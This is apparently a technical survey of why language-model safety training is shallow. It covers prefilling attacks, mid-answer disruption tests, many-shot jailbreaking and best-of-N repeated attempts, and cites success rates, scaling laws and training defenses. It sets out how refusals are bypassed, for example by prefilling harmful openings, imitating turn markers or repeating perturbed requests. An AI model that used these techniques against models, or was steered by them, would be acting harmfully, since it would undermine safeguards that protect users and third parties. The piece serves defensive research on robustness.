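In 2024, Anthropic's customers could write the start of Claude's answer, a technique called prefilling, through its ordinary API. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to get output in a fixed format and keep Claude in character during role-play. But Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, does not support prefilling, and that a prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on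 October 7. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), by the software company Agno, describes the same restriction for Claude 4.6 and later models accessed through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the long-prefill experiment, was due for retirement on June 15, 2026.

The restriction blocks the simplest version of the attack on Anthropic's newer models. It does not protect open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss, because whoever runs one controls all the text it continues. It also does not stop prompts that get a model to write an affirmative opening itself, which leaves a shallowly aligned model about as vulnerable as if someone else had written the opening.

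## Why training concentrates on the first tokens, and whether depth is the right measure

Prefilling a few tokens of a harmful answer undoes most refusals, but the prefill experiments don't explain why training on whole answers has so little effect past the opening. Developers can fix this with more data if the cause is too little data, but they need a different training objective if the objective itself is the cause. Several recent papers argue that the objective is the cause, and one of them also reports an experiment that casts doubt on depth as the right measure.

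### Little to learn after the opening

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu and colleagues start from the fact that a base model can already finish a refusal that someone else has begun. Training it to write "I cannot fulfill your request" greatly changes its prediction at "I", to which the base model assigned a low probability, but barely changes its prediction at "request", which it would have predicted anyway.

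They call this property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text and every small number ε, there is a position t_c such that

$$p_{base}(y_{t+1}\,|\,x,\,y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

Under this definition, the model becomes nearly certain of each next token once it has seen the answer up to position t_c. Any finite answer satisfies this, because t_c could lie beyond its last token, so the definition is informative only if t_c comes early.

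A two-token vocabulary shows why SFT trains a token less as the model becomes more certain of it. The model gives the tokens scores z₁ and z₂, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, with p = e^{z₁}/(e^{z₁} + e^{z₂}) for the refusal token. The derivative of p with respect to z₁ is p(1 − p). The SFT loss is −log p, so its derivative with respect to z₁ is −p(1 − p)/p = −(1 − p). Training therefore pushes z₁ upward in proportion to 1 − p, which approaches zero as p approaches 1.

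| Probability p of the refusal token | Sensitivity of p to its score, p(1 − p) | Push from the SFT loss, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

A first token at 0.05 gets 95 times the push of a later token at 0.99.

Lyu and colleagues prove the same thing for a full vocabulary. Past t_c, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights θ satisfies

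$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,\,y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. Their main theorem extends this from one update to a whole training run. The first update hardly moves the late positions, so the model is still confident there, so the next update hardly moves them either. Late probabilities end up within a chosen tolerance of the base model's, whether the loss is SFT or DPO. One condition is stricter than it looks: the learning rate must shrink in proportion to the number of steps, which caps how far the weights can travel in total. The theorem therefore covers a light round of training and has nothing to say about a heavy one.

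### Probabilities nearer one half than one

The data do not support the assumption of near-certainty. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. It rose sharply after the first positions and levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a soft version of the property and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work equally well.

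That is a fair description of the model, but the bound is still uninformative, because with ε = 0.5 its right-hand side is just C, a limit that holds for any probabilities. The table does show a milder effect, with the push at 0.5 about half what it is at 0.05. But late tokens are far more numerous. In an invented 60-token refusal with five opening tokens at 0.05 and 55 later ones at 0.5, the pushes add up to 4.75 for the opening and 27.5 for the rest. The pushes need not all point the same way, and many would only teach the model to prefer one phrasing of a refusal to another. Still, the arithmetic doesn't show training concentrating on the opening, and the paper measures probabilities rather than gradients.

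SFT has a simpler explanation that needs no theorem, which is that ordinary refusal examples give the model no practice at breaking off a harmful answer, however large the gradients on later tokens are. The confidence argument matters more for DPO, which lowers the probability of every token in a harmful answer. The later tokens would matter a good deal if the base model weren't already fairly confident in them. Its confidence is only 0.5, however, so DPO has some room to change behavior deeper into the answer than SFT does.

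### Where reinforcement learning gets its signal

The proof does not cover RLHF, in which the model learns from answers it writes itself. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) covers RLHF with a different argument, based on when an answer's harmfulness is determined rather than on how confident the model is.

Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training gradient at position t equals the covariance between h_t and the direction of weight change that makes the chosen token more likely. If every possible token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and training does not favor any token over another. Young calls the point after which harm is fully settled the harm horizon.

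Suppose a model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with agreement 10%, and always continues the way it began. The expected harm is 0.1 before the first token, then becomes either 0 or 1 and stays there, so the first token receives all of the training signal. On this view, shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and better optimization or more data won't deepen it.

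The zero depends on the model never changing course. Suppose 5% of the agreeing answers turn back into refusals at some later token. The first token then accounts for about 17 times as much of the variation in harm as the later one. In Young's bound the gradient scales with the square root of this quantity, so the ceiling at the later token is only about four times lower. A model that sometimes catches itself could thus learn from reward to do so more often. (It would have to write some harmful openings during training, which a model that already refuses well rarely does.)

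Young also addresses the fact that real models use the same weights at every position, so training the first token inevitably changes predictions at the hundredth. Young predicts that these changes are unrelated to harm. Late in a harmful answer, the assistant's predictions may differ from the base model's, but it should be no more likely to abandon the harmful answer. The paper is purely mathematical and does not test this prediction, though doing so would be easy. It also treats harm as a known function, whereas a developer has only a reward model's estimate.

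Young's remedy bears more directly on the shape of failure. It adds a penalty, at every position of a harmful answer, for failing to start a refusal. Past the horizon, the exact solution adds μγ^(t−1) to the log-odds of a refusal token at position t, where μ is the strength of the penalty and γ, at most 1, sets how fast it fades with depth. If the base model would start a refusal 1% of the time, then with μ = 5 and γ = 0.99 the trained model does so about 49% of the time at token 10, 6% at token 100 and 1.3% at token 300. With γ = 1, the rate is 60% at every depth. In this idealized setting, the training objective determines whether the prefill curve slopes or stays flat. A real network might not be able to represent the solution, and the loss of fluency grows with depth.

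### Are late tokens simply undertrained?

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that training concentrates on early tokens because of their position. On this account, early tokens get stronger gradients because fewer steps of computation separate them from the loss, and because they influence every later prediction and so collect signal from many loss terms. Later tokens get a weaker signal, regardless of their content. The paper applies this explanation to SFT, RLHF and DPO.

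The first half of this is doubtful for these assistants, which are all transformers. This network design attends to earlier tokens directly, and the loss at token 100 passes back through the same number of layers as the loss at token 1. The two explanations also lead to different predictions about Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, in which the refusal begins after as many as 100 tokens of harmful text, so it is late but also very surprising. If lateness weakened the signal, models should learn these examples poorly. Llama-2-7B-Chat learned them well, as it should if predictability weakens the signal, which favors Lyu and colleagues' explanation.

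Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size by position, but the results they report by position are for other quantities. The KL divergence between the assistant and base versions of Llama falls from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens, which confirms the concentration but doesn't explain it. They also count "base-favored" tokens, which the base model rates higher than the assistant does, as a sign of unfinished training. This count is hard to interpret because it is higher at early positions (45 in harmful contexts) than at later ones (35), although the early positions are supposed to be well trained. Most of the tokens are punctuation and formatting, and base-favored tokens become more frequent after the paper's own remedy is applied.

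One of their experiments is more informative than the theory around it. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answer, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the Instruct model did, in proportion to the gap between them. This exaggerated whatever safety training had changed, and attack success with a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. It could only have helped if the difference between the models already favored safety, so training must have left some preference for safety beyond the fourth token, but one too weak to stop the attack by itself. That is hard to reconcile with Young's prediction that late changes have nothing to do with harm, unless four tokens still fall inside the harm horizon.

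They then trained the same kind of penalty into the weights. The attack success rate with a full opening sentence as the prefill fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 0.5%, practically the same as the 0.8% from Qi and colleagues' recovery training, so the penalty's effectiveness doesn't support one explanation over the other.

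### Refusals that give way halfway through

Depth is not the whole problem, because a model that has been refusing for many tokens can still be made to give a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this by interrupting refusals partway with a short harmful passage and letting the model continue. A prefill is the special case in which the passage comes at the very start. Their theory predicts failures, since a model inclined to continue the latest text will continue a harmful passage as readily as a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both failed more than 75% of the time.

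They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways, using the same 256 harmful instructions and the same harmless ones each time. Ordinary training paired each harmful instruction with a refusal. Training on harmful openings placed 50 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, as Qi and colleagues had done. Training on mid-answer disruptions sampled 32 places in each refusal to insert a 50-token harmful passage, chose the place where the current model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained the model to refuse after the passage. Each figure below is the attack success rate on 330 harmful requests, averaged over three runs.

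| Training | Test | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | Mid-answer | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Ordinary refusals | Prefill | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Harmful openings | Mid-answer | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Harmful openings | Prefill | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Mid-answer disruptions | Mid-answer | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
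| Mid-answer disruptions | Prefill | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |

After ordinary training, the two tests gave almost identical results. Having already begun to refuse did not protect the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the opening tokens alone decide an answer, since they do so only if nothing later contradicts them.

Training on harmful openings helped with both tests, but it left the mid-answer failure rate 13 to 15 percentage points higher than the prefill rate at every length. The training removed about three quarters of the mid-answer failures at 25 tokens and 60% at 100, so Lyu and colleagues seem too harsh when they say that it transfers poorly. But a model can be much deeper by the usual prefill measure and still have a weakness that this measure misses.

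The success of training on disruptions is less surprising than it looks in the table, because each method did best on the test that matched it. Training on disruptions also included some practice with prefills, since sampling places throughout the refusal can include places near its start. On Gemma-2-9B, it did worse than training on openings against 100-token prefills (29.2% versus 22.6%). Robustness probably depends on the range of situations covered in training, and distance from the start is only one dimension of that range.

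The methods also differ in how abruptly refusals fail. Ordinary training had already lost most refusals at 25 tokens, the shortest passage tested, so its steep fall lies somewhere below that length. With the other two methods, refusals declined gradually over the range tested, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on openings produced something closer to a step. Prefill success there rose from 4.2% at 50 tokens, the length used in training, to 20.6% at 75. With training on disruptions, it rose more gently over the same interval, from 4.2% to 10.9%.

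Lyu and colleagues measured all of these rates by matching phrases in the model's next 50 tokens, which probably inflates all of them and may overstate the benefit of the two methods that train the model to restart a refusal. In a separate check using the HarmBench benchmark's own evaluation, disruption training cut the success rate of automatically optimized strings from 34.5% to 2.5%, but the comparison was with the original model, not the other two kinds of training. The paper doesn't report refusals of harmless requests, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

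### Putting an assessment in the first tokens

Ma and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from training's concentration on the first tokens. If a short opening determines the rest of an answer, a developer can put something useful there. In ShallowDefend, the model opens with an assessment and a decision. During reinforcement learning, a simple rule rewards the model when its decision matches the conversation's known label, harmful or ordinary. In one variant, they updated the weights only on tokens up to the decision, not on the reply. The model still became more robust, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests.

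The decision mattered more than the assessment. When the researchers removed the decision line and kept everything else, safety against human-written attacks fell below that of the undefended model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly made the decisions less accurate. So the protection comes from committing to an answer early.

In another test, the model's decision was replaced with "comply" before it wrote the reply. Untrained models became much less safe, while trained models stayed well above them in safety. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the opening, even though the method was deliberately shallow.

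Another test forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety, and longer prefills made little further difference. The trained Llama-3.1-8B resisted short prefills, and its safety declined gradually as they grew longer. The trained Qwen3-8B did only slightly better than its untrained version, and the two converged as the prefill grew. The same method made failure gradual in one model and barely changed it in another, so attributing a curve's shape to the training method after testing a single model would be risky.

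These interventions are better evidence than the paper's KL analysis, which computed the divergence on replies that the original model had written without any assessment or decision. Ma and colleagues report that the effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, but the "decision position" in those replies is only where the decision would fall in the trained model's own answers.

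An early decision is a useful but limited defense. On human-written attacks over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies rose from 38.0% to 58.5% with the rule-based reward and to 71.1% when a separate model judged the replies. Over-refusal on XSB, a second test of harmless requests that look risky, also rose, from 30.0% to 54.4% with the rule-based reward and to 50.0% with the judge model. If an attacker persuades the model that a request is innocent, the model decides to comply, and its early commitment then helps the attacker.

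### Late tokens can be trained

KL measurements, prefill curves and direct interventions in several model families provide good evidence that standard training acts mostly on the opening tokens. In at least some models, however, it also changes later positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer became after safety training. At positions 20 to 100, log probability fell by an average of 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 when training proceeded in stages. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline made a typical token in that range about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model. Pang and colleagues' Llama3.1-8B also kept part of its SFT protection after an affirmative opening sentence.

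Early concentration does not account for all of the brittleness either, since a refusal that is already under way can also collapse. In both cases the model continues the most recent text when it should reconsider it. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's awareness of harm, measured at an inserted start-of-turn marker, grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, so the model probably lacks a point in the middle of an answer at which to act on the harm it can recognize. Training can supply such points, at the start of an answer or further in. Lyu and colleagues did this only with SFT on finished chat models, so it remains unclear whether refusals installed by DPO or RLHF would collapse as easily in the middle of an answer.

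## Long prompts full of bad examples: supervised learning and RLHF compared

Besides prefilling the model's answer with harmful text, an attacker can fill the prompt with a long record of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Language models pick up patterns from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights (in-context learning), and with enough examples the pattern of complying can outweigh refusal training. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) studied this attack mainly on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. It also tracked how the relationship between the number of examples and the attack's effectiveness changed during supervised learning and during reinforcement learning, which makes it a rare direct comparison of the two.

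### One curve, measured during training

Counting harmful answers is too coarse for this purpose. A model that complies once in 10,000 tries and a model that complies once in a million will both score zero on a test of ordinary size. So the researchers took fixed harmful answers and computed the probability that the model gave them after n examples. The results fit a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\,|\,n\text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

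The left side is an average over requests. It is zero if the model is certain to write the harmful answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. As in section 1, C is the starting level of resistance and α is the rate at which it falls. K is the part that remains however many examples the prompt contains. It should be well above zero for long answers, because even a fully compliant model would rarely choose those exact words. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a log-log plot, where C sets the line's height and α sets its steepness.

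Anil and colleagues measured the curve at five points during supervised learning, using examples of an assistant insulting its user. During reinforcement learning, they measured it at five points for insults and three for deceptive requests. Both kinds of training raised C, reinforcement learning sharply. Neither reduced α or significantly changed K.

Reinforcement learning can also make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, which would move the curve without changing which answers the model favors. To check this, the researchers recomputed the insult curve at six settings of temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Changing the temperature had a small effect compared with the rise during training, so sharper or flatter probabilities can't be the main cause.

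The comparison follows the stages of one developer's training rather than training two copies of the same base model with different methods, so the order of the stages and their data could matter as much as the method. The paper also plots its curves without error bars and reports no fitted exponents, so a modest change in α could have gone unnoticed.

Ordinary safety training may contain few prompts of this kind, so the researchers also trained on the attack itself. For supervised learning, they wrote prompts with 1 to 10 examples, mixing harmful and harmless ones, and always ended them with a harmless answer. They then tested the model with up to 30 examples. C rose as training continued, but α was largely unaffected. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attack prompts of up to 10 examples, so that harmful answers would earn low scores. The result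 was the same, and it did not change qualitatively even when attack prompts made up half of all training prompts.

After enough supervised training, the curve for harmless examples went flat. Adding them to the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model would have given one anyway. Training had made harmless answers a strong default, but bad examples still weakened that default at about the same rate as before the training.

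### What a higher starting level is worth

Suppose K is zero and the attack works once the negative log-probability has fallen to some value R. Solving for n gives

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If training doubles C, the attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many examples. This factor is 4 for α = 0.5, as in section 1, 16 for α = 0.25, and about 1,000 for α = 0.1. Raising C therefore gives the most protection to models that learn slowly from examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger values of α, so the same proportional rise in C would protect a larger model less.

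A high enough C could still prevent the attack if the examples needed don't fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. But Anil and colleagues note that the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. With α = 0.5, that 2,500-fold increase would cancel a 50-fold rise in C. They also found that combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak could lower C again.

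### Why the same failure looks gradual and sudden

The table below applies the law to a hypothetical model that gives one-word answers, so its attack success rate equals the probability of the harmful answer. The original model has C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Examples | Negative log-probability, original | Success, original | Success with C doubled | Success with α halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
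| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |

The negative log-probability halves with every fourfold increase in examples, and there is no threshold. Yet someone who sampled 50 answers at each number of examples would probably see no failures at 1 example, one or none at 4, and about 18 at 64. The model would seem to fail abruptly, although the negative log-probability had been falling at the same proportional rate from the start. Doubling C moves the success column down by one row without changing its shape, while halving α spreads the same rise over more rows.

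Real results show the same contrast. Anil and colleagues summarize their sampled answers from Claude 2.0 by saying that the attack fails completely with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. Their detailed figures for four kinds of harmful request are less dramatic:

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
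| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Success starts to rise quickly somewhere between 16 and 64 examples, but no category comes near 90%, so the 10%-to-90% range is undefined. For insults, success passed 50% at around 8 examples and 90% only at 256. That 32-fold increase in examples makes the failure gradual on a logarithmic scale, even though the first half of the curve looks steep.

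One of the paper's measurements can't be converted directly into the other. The negative log-probabilities for deceptive answers were around 500, so the model was almost certain not to produce those exact texts, even at strengths where it often complied with different wording.

A different formula makes the S-shape explicit. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as evidence about which character the model should play. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy, which is some distance from requests for dangerous help. If p is the probability of the answer that matches the bad character, their formula amounts to

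$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma n^{s},$$

where b is the model's initial leaning (negative for a well-trained model), γ is the weight of the evidence, and s is below 1 because each further example counts for less. The evidence grows smoothly, but p stays near zero until the evidence almost cancels b, then climbs quickly and levels off. The crossover comes at n = (−b/γ)^(1/s). The full model, which also covers direct changes to activations, predicted held-out results very well (a correlation of 0.98).

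The two formulas have different implications for abruptness. Under the power law with K = 0, the ratio between the number of examples at 90% success and the number at 10% depends only on α, so training that raises C delays the failure without changing how abrupt it is on a logarithmic scale. Under the log-odds formula, with γ = 1 and s = 0.5, moving b from −4 to −8 shrinks that ratio from about 12 to about 3, although the range widens on a linear scale from 35 examples to 70. Training that only strengthened the initial leaning would therefore make the failure later and, on a logarithmic scale, more abrupt.

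Existing data may not be enough to settle which is right. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a logistic curve, a law derived from Bayes' theorem and two kinds of power law to seven instruction-tuned models, and most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant.

### A defense that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but got a different result when they trained the model against the attack. (Panickssery also worked on the original study.) They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 texts, including ordinary conversations and attack prompts that ended in an appropriate answer. They also tested a defense that needs no training, in which the company running the model removes the special markers for user and assistant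 turns from the user's text. An attacker then has to imitate the markers with ordinary characters, and half of the attack prompts in the fine-tuning data included these imitations.

The table gives the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate at the longest prompts tested, which held 48 examples, or 28 for the third set. A negative slope means the harmful answer became more likely as examples were added.

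| Test set | Original | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Slope, markers stripped | Slope, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 44% | 1% | 2% | −0.022 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | −0.013 | +0.001 |

Stripping the markers made the harmful answers less likely on all four sets. It also flattened the slope for the three sets of harmful requests, but the slope for insults stayed at −0.013. Fine-tuning made the harmful answers even less likely and removed the downward slope on every set except the first.

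Ackerman and Panickssery credit the flatter slopes to the imitation markers in their training data, because without the markers the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Another plausible reason is the length of their training prompts, which held between 8 and 65 examples, so the tests stayed within the trained range. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30. A slope can be flat over the prompt lengths used in training and turn down again at longer ones.

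Their own projection gives some reason to worry about this. On the first test set, they expect the fine-tuned model to begin failing at roughly 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's 8,192-token context window. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so some models already accept prompts well past the projected failure point.

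Fine-tuning did little damage to the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. On a task that the model could only work out from the examples in its prompt, the fine-tuned and original versions performed almost identically with up to 64 examples. This is better than might have been expected from Anil and colleagues, who found similar power laws on harmless tasks and warned that it could be hard to block the attack without damaging in-context learning. However, one artificial task is weak evidence that nothing else was lost. Fine-tuning also reduced over-refusal and barely changed scores on a standard conversation test (7.73 out of 10, from 7.85). In long ordinary conversations, though, the judge preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%, apparently because of a change in style.

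Meta had probably trained this model against the attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the model behaves safely after unsafe demonstrations, and reports that this effectively neutralized attacks with as many as 256 examples. If the 8-billion-parameter version received the same training, the protection did not extend to insults, where the model failed 96% of the time when the prompt contained 48 examples.

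### Later tests and the missing comparison

No published study seems to have repeated the stage-by-stage measurement on a model from 2025 or 2026. The later work described here mostly uses open models from 2024, and it compares finished models or trains them further. Kim and colleagues also found that sampled success did not rise steadily on several open models, but rose, fell and rose again as prompts grew longer.

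The closest available comparison comes from Arora and colleagues, who tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the initial probability of harmful behavior, but the behavior came back with enough examples of it in the prompt. This agrees with the result for Claude 2.0, although comparing only the base and final models can't separate the effects of supervised learning from those of the preference training that followed it.

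The researchers did test SFT and DPO separately, in very small models trained from scratch on artificial data. Each document came from one of five random sources. They trained the models to favor one source, then used examples in the prompt to try to restore the models' ability to predict the other four. Small amounts of SFT mainly changed how likely a model was to assume each source at the outset, and changed little of what it had learned about them. DPO altered more of that knowledge, and as DPO training continued, all the fitted laws described the curves less well. So a preference method can change the shape of this kind of curve, at least in a toy setting. But DPO also made the models worse at predicting the source they had been trained to favor, so some of the change was damage to the models.

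## Repeated attempts: what an average curve can and cannot show

An attacker can repeat a request instead of writing a long prompt. The strength of the attack is then the number of attempts, N, and the degradation curve shows the share of harmful requests that have succeeded at least once by attempt N. These curves usually climb smoothly, but averaging over requests can produce a smooth curve by itself, so the smoothness doesn't show that refusals wear down gradually.

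In the simplest case, with no randomness, a model refuses each of 100 requests up to some threshold of attack strength and answers it above that threshold. If the thresholds run evenly from 1 to 100, the attack success rate rises in a straight line, one percentage point per step, even though the model switches from refusing to answering in a single step on every request. If all the thresholds are 50, the rate jumps from 0% to 100%. The curve shows how the thresholds differ between requests. As long as a stronger attack never does worse than a weaker one, a narrow rise in the average implies that most requests failed abruptly. A wide rise is compatible with abrupt or gradual failure on each request.

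Repeated attempts reveal even less about a single request. If each attempt has the same small probability of success, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22 times as many attempts as a 10% chance, however the model was trained (see section 1).

### Three models that fail 1% of the time

The average over many requests is more informative. All N independent attempts at a request fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the expected attack success rate is

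$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^N\right],$$

where the average runs over requests. The order of operations matters here. Putting the average p into the formula for a single request is correct only if every request has the same p. Otherwise it overstates success, because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, and differences between requests therefore increase the share that survives.

The three invented models below all give harmful answers on 1% of single attempts.

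| Invented model | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every request has p = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Spread: p follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| Split: 1% of requests always succeed, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The Beta distribution is a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. This one gives about 18% of requests a p above 0.01 and half of them a p below roughly 1 in 16,000. Its success rate has an exact formula:

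$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{9.9+j}{10+j}.$$

Each factor is the share of surviving requests that also survive the next attempt. The first attempt breaks 1% of the requests, while the 101st breaks 0.09% of those that remain. The rate falls only because earlier attempts have already broken the requests that were easiest to break, although the model may look as if it is becoming more resistant.

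The spread model passes 10% after 18 attempts, not much later than the uniform model, but would take around 95 billion attempts to reach 90%. The split model never reaches 10%. A benchmark that tries each request once would give all three models the same score.

### Where the power law comes from

Much of this discussion draws on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), in which Hughes, Price and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, with small random changes to the text each time. They checked the flagged answers by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given a harmful answer to 41% of the requests after 100 attempts and to 78% after 10,000. For most models, the negative logarithm of the attack success rate fell roughly as a power law, aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts.

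Once success on a single request is nearly certain, the negative logarithm of its success probability is about (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the average's slower, power-law decline to the requests with the smallest p.

After N attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, and nearly all with p well below 1/N have not. The share still unbroken is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/N. If the density of p near zero behaves like Cp^(b−1), that share is

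$$\int_0^{1/N} C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp = \frac{C}{b}\,N^{-b},$$

which is a power law. The exact treatment changes only the constant, from C/b to CΓ(b), where Γ is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b for large N, the density near zero must have this form. In the spread model b is 0.1, so each tenfold increase in attempts eventually breaks only about a fifth of the remaining requests.

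The exponent here therefore measures how many requests are nearly unbreakable. If training cut every p to a tenth of its value, the attacker would need ten times as many attempts for the same result, which would raise the intercept but leave the exponent unchanged. To lower the exponent, training would have to reduce p unevenly, so that more requests have a p very close to zero. The exponent for many-shot prompts, which neither supervised learning nor RLHF reduced, is a different quantity that describes how the probability of fixed harmful answers changed as examples were added.

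Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Halving the negative logarithm therefore takes about 15 times as many attempts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 4 times as many for GPT-4o mini. Hughes and colleagues describe the slopes as consistent across many models, but that seems overstated given this difference.

The evidence for exponential behavior on each request is also weaker for jailbreaks than for the mathematics problems that Schaeffer and colleagues also studied. The mathematics data had 10,000 independent attempts per problem, while the jailbreak attempts were sampled in batches of 60 and sampling stopped once a request had succeeded, which leaves little information about that request's p. Schaeffer and colleagues treat this as a minor correction. It doesn't affect their theorems, but it limits how well anyone can check the independence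 assumption with these data.

### Why some curves end exponentially

A power law needs requests with p arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose instead that p is spread evenly between a minimum m and a maximum M. For large N the unbroken share is then approximately

$$\frac{(1-m)^{N+1}}{(M-m)(N+1)}.$$

When m is above zero, the exponential term in the numerator eventually dominates. For example, if no request has a p below 0.001, another 5,000 attempts will break at least 99% of the requests still unbroken, regardless of how p is distributed across them.

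Llama 3 8B Instruct behaved this way. The attack's success rate rose faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to a lack of very resistant requests, since the attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts. Some of those successes may have been judging errors. Hughes and colleagues checked the results by hand and report a final rate of 94% for Llama, noting that their attack had stopped early on requests where the automated judge was wrong. The explanation for the fast rise still looks right, but we can't conclude from the data that this model has no very resistant requests.

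Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the attack can also change the form of the curve. Without an adversarial string in the prompt, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts fell slowly, as a power of N. With an optimized string added, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's curve gained an exponential term, while a stronger OpenAI model's curve stayed close to a power law. Under their theorem, the curve follows a power law at large N if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and it falls exponentially if even the safest request has some minimum probability above zero of getting a harmful answer. On this account, an exponential decline does indicate a strong attack on a weak model.

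### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, published in September, disputes both the pure power law and this reading of the exponential turn. The paper borrows a model from the physics of glasses, in which a system sits in a trap until it happens to jump a barrier. Here the trap is refusal, and the probability that one attempt succeeds is

$$p = e^{-\alpha-\eta/T}.$$

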